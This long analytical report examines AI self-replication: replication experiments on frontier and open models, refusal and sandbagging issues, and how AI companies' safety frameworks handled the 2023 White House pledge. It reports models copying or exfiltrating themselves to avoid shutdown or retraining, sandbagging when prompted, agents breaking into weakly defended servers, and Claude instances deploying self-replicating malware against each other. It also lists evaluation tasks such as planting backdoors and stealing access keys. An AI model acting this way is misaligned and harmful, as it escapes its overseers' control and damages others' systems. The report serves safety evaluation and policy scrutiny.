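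A harness can also limit a model's performance. In Palisade's runs with open models, the first agent had to hand the copying over to a second one, and the largest losses came at this handover. The researchers attributed most of these later failures to time limits and to agents running out of working memory, "rather than capability limits". That seems a little generous, because replication requires managing a long job within a limited memory. Fine-tuning the models for the task, which the researchers didn't do, could well have raised the scores.

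Success rates also depend on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Palisade excluded those runs, which gives a success rate of 33%. Counting them as failures lowers it to 15%. Kinniment and colleagues went further in 2023 by overwriting refusals and letting the model continue, because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. Excluding refusals is clearly right for an open model, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. For a model available only through its developer's service, the lower figure is closer to what an ordinary customer would get. The July 2023 commitment concerns a model's capacity, which favours the higher figure.

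### Prepared targets and real services

The 2023 agents worked partly on the real internet, with real accounts at Amazon's cloud service and a phone service. Human overseers checked actions that might affect other people and sometimes simulated the result. Later groups moved towards closed environments. The Fudan team wrote a small imitation of Google's login system, and Anthropic simulated its devices. Closed environments make tests safer and easier to repeat, but they remove many of the obstacles that stopped the agents in 2023, such as security checks on sign-up pages.

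Palisade's intercontinental chain ran on real rented machines, but the targets were still the researchers' own. Each target had one simple weakness and no defences such as a firewall or intrusion detection. Each also stored login details where an intruder could find them, which Air and colleagues admit is rare in practice, and the models received the target's address. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected the outcome to look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

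Network monitoring could help detect self-replication, because the weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes and a transfer of that size is visible on a network. Air and colleagues argue that companies working with AI routinely move files this large, and that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to notice an intrusion. Both points are fair, but they apply best to organisations that already run AI servers. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, which they did not test.

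### Models that recognise a test

Shevlane and colleagues worried in 2023 that a model might behave well only while it knew it was being tested. A model might also deliberately fail a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. According to techUK, AISI found that some models can sandbag in controlled environments when prompted to. This finding does not show whether any model has sandbagged in a replication test without being prompted.

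The rising scores offer some reassurance that recent models don't routinely hide this ability, since Opus 4.6 produced working copies in 81% of its runs. But this reassurance applies only to models that do well. When a strong model scores near zero, testers need evidence beyond the score to tell whether it failed deliberately.

A model can also score higher when it detects that it is being tested, because it may attempt things it would otherwise decline. Air and colleagues described the same task in different ways and found that the Qwen models often refused when it looked like unauthorised access, but refused less consistently when the instructions presented it as an exercise or a safety test. A model's behaviour when it detects a test is therefore a poor guide to what it would do for an unknown user outside one.

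### Ability and inclination

All the success rates above come from models that were told to replicate or spread. There is less evidence on whether a model would do so without being told to, and it comes from more artificial situations.

Air and colleagues collect several examples of models trying to replicate or exfiltrate themselves. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that over half of the models they tested attempted to replicate when given access to a computer cluster and put under operational pressure. In a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to exfiltrate its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5%. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the models' measured ability to do it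 rose.

The Fudan researchers report a single case in which they asked a system to read a notice about an upgrade that would permanently shut it down, and to try to keep the system in "persistent operation" during the change. It copied itself to another server. The researchers present this as replication without explicit instructions, which is literally true, but an instruction to keep a system running comes close to asking for a copy.

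In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which it gave three instances of the same Claude model competing goals in a shared programming job. The instances deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Anthropic had designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real use. This is less direct evidence about self-replication, because nothing in the account suggests that Claude was copying itself. But nobody had set out to make the agents spread anything, and a model that resorts to self-spreading code when its job is obstructed is harder to trust with the ability to replicate.

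These results suggest that particular circumstances can trigger the behaviour and that it is otherwise rare, but they don't support an estimate of how often it would occur in ordinary use. Some experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques. In that case, the model's own inclination hardly matters once it no longer refuses.

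### Measured ability in late 2026

The four parts of replication have advanced very unevenly.

Getting a copy running is close to solved for strong models. Opus 4.6 started a model on the target in 34 of its 36 runs without a refusal, and smaller open models can do the same less reliably. In 2023, no agent could set up GPT-J on a rented server.

Models can obtain computers by breaking into weakly defended ones. The best models broke into Palisade's machines in nearly every run, and the open models broke into the first target in between a third and four fifths of their runs. There is no comparable result for a well-defended network. The evidence on whether models can obtain money comes mainly from AISI's 2025 finding that they did relatively well at it in simplified tests.

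Anyone can download an open model's weights. None of these studies measured how hard it is to obtain the weights of Claude, GPT or Gemini, because the researchers used another model's weights instead. Size is also an obstacle. Nolan writes that some of the largest models may have upwards of 5 trillion parameters. At the same storage per parameter as Qwen3.5-122B, the file for such a model would be about 5 terabytes, roughly forty times as large as the one Palisade's agents moved, and only a data centre could run the model.

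Tests have found the least evidence of persistence. Models struggled with it on RepliBench in 2025, and no defender was trying to remove the copies in the 2026 replication experiments.

No study has combined all four parts under real conditions, so nobody has demonstrated full autonomous replication and adaptation. Since 2024 or early 2025, open models, apparently including some of Meta's, have had the more modest ability that the July 2023 text literally describes. The newest Claude and GPT models in Palisade's tests date from February and March 2026. Companies have released stronger models since, so the published success rates probably understate what the best models can now do.

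## What the signatories reported by the end of 2024

By the end of 2024, three of the first seven signatories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had published results from a test of self-replication. Meta had told a journalist that it did not specifically test for this, and Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft had published nothing to suggest that they did. Wang and colleagues, who carried out the fullest check on the commitments, scored the range of risks covered by each company's red-teaming. They passed OpenAI and Anthropic but failed Google, for a reason unrelated to self-replication.

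### Anthropic's five tasks

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, published in March 2024, treats autonomous replication as one of three possible sources of catastrophe, next to biological and cyber abilities. The company tested Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the family, in a version that refused fewer requests, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Opus had to:

- add a secret way in to Flask, a toolkit that many programmers use to build websites
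- fine-tune an open model so that it would behave harmfully whenever it saw a secret phrase
- steal users' access keys from a service resembling Anthropic's own, with a basic attack on its database
- set up a fake version of Anthropic's service that steals its callers' keys while answering them normally
- write a worm, driven by a language model, that steals keys and spreads to poorly protected machines on the same network

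Only the last task involves self-copying, and the worm would presumably use the stolen keys to call a model running elsewhere, so Opus did not have to move any weights. The other four tasks cover skills that a replicating system might need, such as deceiving people and exploiting vulnerable software.

Anthropic had decided in advance that Opus would trigger a warning if it passed at least three of the five tasks, where a pass meant succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic reported that Opus was "clearly below" this threshold because it failed at least three tasks, so it could have been one pass short or more. The only pass reported in the card was on an easier version of the fake service task, in which Opus did not have to register a misspelled web address and run the service there.

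Opus also installed and ran an open model, which none of ARC Evals' agents had managed in 2023. It then fine-tuned a smaller model on data it had generated. Some of this progress came from easier conditions, since Anthropic gave Opus a machine that already had graphics processors. Opus got stuck when it had to train the full-sized model across several processors. Anthropic attributed most of Opus's failures to simple mistakes, invented facts and giving up too soon.

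Anthropic sometimes simplified a task, reasoning that a model that failed the easier version would also fail the full one. It also stopped before ten attempts when Opus was making no progress. Both shortcuts are reasonable for ruling out an ability if the testers have elicited the model's best performance, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could still improve its elicitation.

### A coding test for the next model

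Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It was stronger than Opus, solving 64% of the problems in a company test of fixing bugs and adding features to real software, against 38% for Opus. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* describes safety tests on weapons, cyber and "autonomous capabilities". For autonomy, Anthropic tested whether the model could write professional-quality code that passed a set of checks, much like the company's ordinary coding test. The addendum describes no replication task.

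Coding ability is worth measuring, since a model that can't debug a program is unlikely to get a copy of itself running. But it is weak evidence that a model can rent a server, install a model there and keep it running. The addendum doesn't describe a self-replication test, and the term "autonomous capabilities" doesn't show that Anthropic ran one.

METR, formerly ARC Evals, also did an "initial exploration" of the model's autonomy, and the British AI Safety Institute tested a nearly final version. The addendum gives neither group's results.

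Anthropic explained that its own safety policy did not require the full set of tests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a new model needs testing before release once it has used four times the computing power of the last model tested, and the company's most capable model gets a new test every three months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached that multiple. The White House pledge has no such rule and applies to every major public release within its scope. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably within scope even if the "industry frontier" moves with each new model, because it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on most benchmarks in Anthropic's own comparison.

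### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's best-known replication result, for GPT-4, came out four months before the commitments. In August 2024, OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card*, which it wrote it was sharing "consistent with our voluntary commitments to the White House". More than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had tested the model from March to June. OpenAI's list of what they examined includes illegal and violent content, misinformation, bias, private information, impersonation, copyright and scientific ability, but not self-replication.

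The omission partly reflects GPT-4o's new ability to hold a spoken conversation, and OpenAI asked the red-teamers to concentrate on risks from speech. The card covers OpenAI's own evaluations of dangerous abilities, and those of third parties, separately from the external red-teaming, so the omission doesn't mean that OpenAI ignored replication.

It is less clear how much attention OpenAI gave to its internal tests. Transformer relayed a Washington Post report that the company had rushed them through in one week, and quoted an OpenAI whistleblower who said, "We basically failed at the process." The outside red-teamers had months, but they worked on other subjects.

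Wang and colleagues write that the system card for o1, which OpenAI released in full in December 2024, covers all the risk areas in the commitments. They say this in a single sentence and do not say what the card reports about self-replication.

Google's evidence is a 2024 paper in which Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 for self-proliferation. They described the tasks and the model's partial successes in more detail than OpenAI had given for GPT-4.

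### The companies that showed no test

Meta's position is the clearest of the remaining four because a spokesperson told Transformer in July 2024 that the company had tested for autonomous cyber abilities but not specifically for self-replication.

A cyber test covers one part of replication, which is obtaining computers by breaking into them, but it is a poor substitute for testing the rest. A model that already has the password to a second machine, as Meta's Llama models apparently did in the Fudan experiments, doesn't need to hack anything. Skill at hacking also doesn't guarantee a working copy, as Palisade's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 later showed.

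Meta's written reports are consistent with what the spokesperson said. Meta and several other companies wrote up their safety policies for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to Wang and colleagues, Meta's document covers red-teaming on weapons and privacy breaches, but they found no evidence in it of tests on self-replication or tool use. The model card for Llama 3.3, from December 2024, reports evaluations of cybersecurity, child safety and weapons risks.

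Microsoft published less about testing for self-replication and autonomy. Transformer reported that Microsoft did not appear to test for self-replication, citing Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies' safety work for the site AI Lab Watch. The article included no reply from Microsoft. Wang and colleagues reached the same view because PyRIT, Microsoft's public red-teaming toolkit, covers many risks but not autonomy or self-replication. This evidence is rather indirect, since Microsoft's testers could have run tests that the toolkit doesn't include. Microsoft also published red-teaming results in the technical report for Phi-4, which Wang and colleagues treated as its flagship model.

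One of the Qwen models that copied themselves in the Fudan team's trials was the same size as Phi-4. This weakens the argument that Microsoft had little need of such a test because Phi-4 is a small model and the most powerful models Microsoft sold came from OpenAI, which had its own testers.

Amazon's documents describe several rounds of red-teaming for safety, security, privacy, truthfulness and fairness. Its technical report for Nova, a family of models released in December 2024, also describes evaluations of weapons risks. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon tested for self-replication or for the effects of tool use.

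Inflection, the smallest of the seven, also wrote a safety policy for the British summit. It said that it was expanding its red-teaming on weapons risks and that its safety team had the authority to block malicious users. Wang and colleagues write that its testing at the time did not cover all the risks in the commitments, but they do not say which ones were missing.

### What the companies told reporters

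Two news organisations asked the first seven signatories for a general account of their progress. In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review received replies from all but Inflection. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, her article reported more signs of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing and public reporting.

In November, Miller (2024) collected new answers for *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, written for MLex, a regulatory news service. Inflection sent only a general statement, in which its new chief executive, Sean White, said the company was continuing to work on pre-release evaluation and on internal and external red-teaming. The other six companies gave details, and all said that their own staff and outsiders had tested their latest systems before release.

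None of the answers in Miller's article mentions self-replication. OpenAI said that a separate preparedness team tested whether people could misuse its models to cause cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear harm. In March 2023 OpenAI had discussed replication as something a model might do on its own, but the article doesn't cover that part of its testing. Either OpenAI or Miller may have left it out.

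Miller also quotes Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser who had worked on the commitments, as saying in September 2024 that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a model card with each major system. Buchanan gave tests for hallucinations, or invented facts, as an example of what the cards contain. By that standard, a company keeps its promise by publishing a card, regardless of which risks the card covers. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, was less satisfied. He told Transformer that even where companies claimed to have done thorough red-teaming, "we don't know exactly what they are testing for".

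Transformer got a direct answer from Meta because it asked about a specific line in the commitments. The broader inquiries let each company choose which activities to describe, so a company that had never tested for self-replication could give a long and accurate answer without mentioning it.

### The study of sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues were more systematic. They searched the companies' own reports, policies and announcements by hand for evidence for their 30 yes-or-no indicators, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to check for anything they had missed. They accepted only what a company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, which ruled out news reports and leaks.

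OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was about 53%, or 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published with the conference proceedings. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

The two scorers initially gave the same answer in 363 of the 480 cases (75.6%), which the study calls substantial agreement. This percentage slightly overstates the method's reliability, because two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. If each scorer passed about 53% of the items, in line with the final average, chance agreement is about 0.50 and kappa is roughly (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51, which researchers usually call moderate. After the initial scoring,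 the whole team discussed every disagreement, so the final scores should be more reliable than the first ones.

Self-replication falls under the study's coverage indicator, which measures whether a company's red-teaming covered all five topics listed in the first pledge. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed. The study's company tables give several different reasons for the other 14 companies' failures, so a failure does not necessarily mean that a company did not test for self-replication.

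| Reason for failing the coverage indicator | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| No evidence of testing for self-replication | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft |
| No coverage of system interaction and tool use | Google |
| Too little on weapons and cyber | Nvidia |
| Some testing, but short of the full range | IBM, Inflection |
| No relevant evidence of testing on specific risks | Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |

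So the study names self-replication as a gap for only three of the 14. (For Amazon and Meta it names tool use as well.)

### Where the measure misleads

A company had to cover all five matters to pass and got no credit for covering four, so Google scored the same as Palantir, for which the scorers found no red-teaming at all. This is a defensible way to test whether a company kept the whole promise, which listed all five, but a failing score does not show which of them the company covered.

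Google's failing score looks harsh even by the study's own standards. The scorers relied on the Gemini 1.0 technical report, where they found nothing on the effects of tool use. But DeepMind's self-proliferation tests required the same model to operate a cloud service, which is a fairly demanding kind of tool use. The study counted research papers as evidence, so the scorers could have given Google credit for the paper on these tests.

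Anthropic passed, but judged by its table entry alone, it should have failed. The reason given for the pass is that Anthropic described red-teaming on national security, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on trust and safety. The entry doesn't mention self-replication or tool use, the two gaps for which Amazon and Meta failed.

Elsewhere in the same table, under safety evaluations, Wang and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing results on autonomous replication in its Claude 3.5 addendum. The document they cite has the title of the June 2024 addendum, in which Anthropic describes only the coding test. The replication results are in the earlier card for Claude 3. Anthropic did publish a replication test, so a passing score on that point is right for the company, but the evidence in the table doesn't support it. The test was also on a different model from the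 one Wang and colleagues scored, which was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Several of the other scores also depend on documents that do not match the flagship model. Wang and colleagues judged Meta's coverage by its 2023 policy document, although the flagship was Llama 3.3. They judged Amazon's by a service card for Titan Text Premier rather than the report on Nova. They listed Gemini 1.0 as Google's flagship at the end of 2024, although Google had offered Gemini 1.5 for much of that year. These choices probably did not change Meta's result on self-replication, given what its spokesperson said, but they make Amazon's and Google's scores less certain.

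The study also scored the later signatories against the July wording, without the relevance clause added in the September 2023 text. Adobe and Stability AI therefore failed even though their image generators could not plausibly copy themselves. Elsewhere, the study did make exceptions for commitments that did not apply. It gave companies that make no audio or images an automatic pass on watermarking, and gave Palantir one on protecting weights because Palantir did not seem to develop frontier models. With a similar exception for self-replication, Adobe would still have failed because it had also shown nothing on the other matters, but its failure is not evidence that it neglected self-replication.

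#### Whether silence should count as failure

A score of zero in the study means that the search did not find enough evidence, which might be because the company did nothing or published nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that only the sixth pledge, on public reporting, committed companies to publishing information. They defend their approach on the grounds that the commitments were high-profile and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

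They could have made a stronger case, because the first pledge also commits companies to disclosing their red-teaming procedures in both versions of the White House text. It is therefore fair to mark a silent company down for its conduct under the pledge as a whole.

The company may still have run a test. The rule against news reports excluded Meta's own statement, the best evidence in the record, and so makes it harder to tell a company that did nothing from one that kept quiet. The study's entries for Meta and Amazon are almost identical, though Meta had said what it did and Amazon had not.

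### The seven scored on self-replication alone

Asking only whether the company had published a test of one of its models' ability to replicate, or of the skills the model would need to do so, gives a more useful result.

| Company | Public evidence by the end of 2024 | Coverage indicator | Self-replication alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Five replication tasks for Claude 3, then only a coding test for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pass | Yes, for Claude 3 |
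| Google | Self-proliferation tasks for Gemini 1.0 | Fail | Yes |
| OpenAI | ARC's test of GPT-4, and o1's system card as Wang and colleagues read it | Pass | Yes |
| Meta | Statement that it did not specifically test | Fail | No |
| Microsoft | A toolkit that leaves out self-replication | Fail | No evidence |
| Amazon | Red-teaming on other risks | Fail | No evidence |
| Inflection | Red-teaming on weapons risks | Fail | No evidence |

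Three companies pass instead of two, and only one of the other four is a confirmed failure. For the period after July 2023, the evidence for OpenAI is the least direct of the three, because it relies on a one-sentence verdict about o1 from scorers who were careless in assessing Anthropic. Still, the verdict would be wrong only if they had seriously misread the o1 card.

Anthropic and Google had measured parts of self-replication and inferred the rest. Neither company asked its model to copy its own weights, so a strict scorer might fail them too, since the pledge concerns models that "make copies of themselves". That seems too strict, because most of the skills are the same whichever model the system installs, and a company has good reason not to give a model its own weights for a test.

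The scores also rate each company as a whole, although the pledge applies to each major release. Anthropic ran several rounds of replication tests on Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, but described none for the stronger model it released that June. If the pledge required significant attention to self-replication for every major release, Anthropic's record is better for Opus than for the later model.

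### Whether the pledge caused any testing

There is no clear evidence that the pledge changed what the first seven companies tested. None of them clearly went from showing no interest in replication before July 2023 to testing for it afterwards. ARC had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the commitments existed. Google DeepMind staff had helped write the May 2023 paper that recommended tests of self-proliferation, so the tests that DeepMind published in 2024 continued work it was already planning. The other four companies have no known history of such tests, and none had published one by the end of 2024.

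In this small group, each company's interest before the pledge predicts its record afterwards. All seven had signed, so signing can't explain why some tested and others did not. Wang and colleagues reached a similar view about the commitments as a whole. Both the first seven and the September group had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so they suspect that the first seven scored higher because the commitments better fit their existing practices.

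However, a promise can also lead a company to continue testing that it would otherwise have dropped. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's own policy did not require the full tests, but the company ran a smaller set anyway. It wrote in the Anthropic addendum that its view of regular testing "is reflected in" its commitments to the White House, to the G7 and at the Seoul summit. Together, the three promises plausibly made it harder to release the model without any safety tests. But these tests used coding as a stand-in for autonomy, and Anthropic described no replication test for the model.

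Other statements by the companies are weaker evidence that the commitments changed what they did. In the Claude 3 card, Anthropic wrote that its safety policy "overlaps substantially" with the White House commitments, and OpenAI called its GPT-4o card "consistent with" them. Either statement could be true of something the company had always intended to do.

Anthropic also kept a public page on how it was meeting its voluntary commitments, a practice that Wang and colleagues recommended to other companies. In a version dated November 2024, Anthropic (2024) describes its tests and outside evaluations and names the commitments they relate to. For risk assessment, it names the G7 code of conduct and two sets of pledges from Seoul. It lists the White House's safety commitments only at the end, without linking them to any particular action, and does not mention self-replication anywhere on the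 page. If Anthropic had started testing because of the White House, it would probably have said so there, though the omission may just be an editorial choice.

By the end of 2024, it was almost impossible to separate the effect of one promise from another. President Biden's October 2023 executive order had asked large developers for the results of replication tests, and all seven of the first signatories had joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments should require each company to report its actions after six months, partly to show whether it changed its behaviour. Such a report in January 2024 would have come before the Seoul commitments, and might have shown whether Meta or Amazon had considered a replication test and decided against it.

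The line about self-replication helped people outside the companies. Stein-Perlman could point to a specific promise that Microsoft and Meta did not seem to be keeping, and a journalist asked Meta about it and got an answer. That answer does not seem to have led to a test. When Meta released Llama 3.3 five months later, the safety evaluations in its model card still covered cybersecurity, child safety and weapons.

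## How company safety frameworks took over the question, 2023 to 2026

The July 2023 commitments named self-replication but set no test result that would require a company to act. Within ten months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each set such thresholds in a safety framework, a company's own policy on which dangerous abilities it looks for and what it will do if a model has them. All three frameworks included a threshold for self-replication. Each company later removed it, mostly replacing it with thresholds for models that can automate AI research.

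### Three companies set a threshold

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, two months after the White House announcement. The policy borrows from the biosafety levels used in laboratories, where more dangerous germs call for stricter precautions. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its newest model, at AI Safety Level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or showed "autonomous replication in the lab". The policy defined the latter as an overall success rate of 50% on tasks Anthropic had developed in consultation with Paul Christiano and ARC Evals.

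Anthropic also treated replication as a loss-of-control risk, whereas the White House text had left open whether it belonged there or with misuse. The company listed misuse as one source of catastrophic risk and "autonomy and replication" as another, and wrote that autonomous systems could become dangerous "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them".

The policy was stricter than the White House pledge in several other ways. A model reached level 3 if it could pass with extra training and tools that cost less than 1% of its original training, whereas ARC had been unable to fine-tune GPT-4. Anthropic's duty began before any public release, because it promised to have stronger protection for the weights in place before training such a model. It also promised to pause training if the precautions were not ready. However, the tasks left a large gap by assuming that no human would try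 to stop the model, and Anthropic acknowledged that an ability measured this way posed much less risk.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company described the framework as part of how it was meeting its July commitments. It tracked four categories of risk, one of them "model autonomy", and graded each from low to critical. A model that could rent a cloud server or complete a paid odd job online would score medium for autonomy. It would score critical if it could do any of the following:

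- "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction
- get its own weights out past the security then in place
- carry out AI research entirely by itself

OpenAI would not develop a model further if its risk was still rated critical after safeguards, but this threshold was much higher than Anthropic's. A model that completed half of a set of laboratory tasks might have triggered level 3 at Anthropic but scored only medium at OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that autonomy would let people misuse models on a large scale, and that a model able to replicate or escape would be very difficult to control.

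Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. The framework set seven "critical capability levels", meaning abilities that could make a model dangerous unless the company took precautions. The only level for autonomy described a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". This covered more of the replication process than Anthropic's threshold, since the model had to find the money and keep the copies running.

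Google DeepMind nevertheless treated self-replication as a form of misuse. It defined the whole autonomy category as the risk of people misusing capable agents, and left models that act against humans to future versions of its framework. Three signatories had therefore interpreted the same line of the White House text differently, one as a risk of losing control, one as a risk of misuse, and one as both.

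### Anthropic turns to automated research

Anthropic replaced its replication threshold on 15 October 2024. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required stronger safeguards if a model crossed either of two thresholds, one for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and one for autonomous AI research. A model would cross the second if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up improvements in AI.

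Such an ability is hard to test directly, so Anthropic added an earlier checkpoint, which was the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model below the checkpoint could not have crossed the research threshold. Anthropic mentioned autonomous replication only in brackets, as an example of other abilities that might deserve attention once a model reached the checkpoint. (It still wrote that the policy helped satisfy its White House commitments.)

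Anthropic explained the change in a changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It had originally chosen replication as a provisional threshold while it worked out what the real threats were. It had since concluded that replication, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for level 3 safeguards. That argument is reasonable for a low threshold, because a model that passes half of a set of laboratory tasks is a long way from surviving on the internet. But it supports raising the threshold, which Anthropic could have done by adopting something like Google DeepMind's definition.

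Critics had already questioned what the old threshold measured. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think-tank paper, found the version Anthropic used for Claude 3 "difficult to quantify in terms of societal risk" and argued that companies should define thresholds by the probability of a catastrophe. Such thresholds would be ideal, but nobody in 2024 could have calculated that probability from a score on five replication tasks.

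Anthropic's testing seems to have moved away from replication before its policy did. In June 2024 the company used a coding test to check the autonomy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In October, Anthropic (2026) admitted on the policy's update page that its latest evaluations had replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the policy with tasks it considered a stronger test, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text as well. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* records a dispute over whether this was a quiet change of rules. One verdict there is that the company "didn't clearly change policy", though it may have chosen a poor warning test.

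Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic split the research threshold in two, separating the automation of an entry-level job from a dramatic acceleration of progress. In May, it narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. For the research threshold, Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from AI systems carrying out sabotage while remaining inside the company, which did not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

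### The thresholds of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

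Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The version in force since 8 July 2026 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results later. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to models that AI companies use internally and that might tamper with the training of their successors. The fourth covers automated research. None of the four mentions replication, although a model that secretly copied itself out of the company might raise concerns under the third.

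Anthropic's models would cross its research threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress ran at double its normal rate, at least plausibly because of automation. Anthropic illustrates the second condition with a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, developers would make two such years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

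In July the company added that a constant overall rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It argued that other factors may be slowing research at the same time, so the trend might continue instead of accelerating. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A replication test is cruder, but an outsider can understand the result and sometimes repeat the test.

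### OpenAI makes replication a research topic

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI split up the "model autonomy" category in its *Preparedness Framework*. Self-improvement became a tracked category, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a "research category", as did long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long and harmful series of actions without human direction.

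OpenAI commits to much more for tracked categories than for research categories. For a tracked category, it tests each covered model before deployment, sets thresholds in advance and withholds a model that crosses one until adequate safeguards are in place. For a research category, it promises to study the threat, work on ways to measure it and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". It has not promised to run a replication test on any particular model. The response it lists for replication is to convert it into a tracked category, and it has left that decision for later.

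An ability has to meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it:

1. There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure it.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm would be new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

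OpenAI wrote that the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough for a tracked category, but it did not go through its criteria one by one. Measurability is unlikely to have been the obstacle, because OpenAI had measured replication in 2024 and the British government published RepliBench in the same month as the new framework. The criterion that harm be instantaneous or irremediable arguably favours tracking, since a system that spreads across many machines could be very hard to remove. The most likely difficulties are plausibility and severity. Researchers can show that a model copies itself, but explaining how the copies would go on to kill thousands of people is much harder, particularly if they are slow, expensive to run and easy to find.

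The definition of replication also has an awkward exclusion. It covers a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, either on instruction or "at its own initiative", but only if it does so without using abilities from the tracked categories. Cybersecurity is one of those categories, so a model that spreads by breaking into other people's servers, as the models in the 2026 experiments by Air and colleagues did, would seem to fall under cybersecurity instead of replication.

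That may not be a gap, because OpenAI has thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the "high" level if it can automate either entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model before it uses the model widely inside the company. OpenAI worries that a model that combined hacking with long-range autonomy might get past the systems that confine and monitor it, which is close to the fear behind the replication line. But a model that can exploit one simple weakness and install itself on the machine could still be well below the "high" level.

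Critics quickly attacked the new structure. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that OpenAI downgraded or excluded key areas of risk, including persuasion, which it removed altogether. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category in which a high score triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that scored high on AI research but not on hacking would need stronger security, but not those safeguards.

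Some of what OpenAI removed has come back in a weaker form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a three-tier category for loss of control. One example at the top tier is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This resembles replication, but with an opponent trying to stop the model, which most replication tests lack. A model at that tier is also supposed to outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, and the small open models that have copied themselves in experiments fall far short of that. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

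### Google DeepMind moves autonomy under research

Google DeepMind had aimed to put its first framework into practice by early 2025. It published the second version on 4 February 2025, so the autonomy level may have had little time in use. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises that version as covering misuse and deceptive alignment, which is when a model only appears to share its developers' goals. In 2024, the company had left deceptive alignment for later. Its approach now relied on what it called instrumental reasoning levels, intended to give warning when a model starts to think deceptively.

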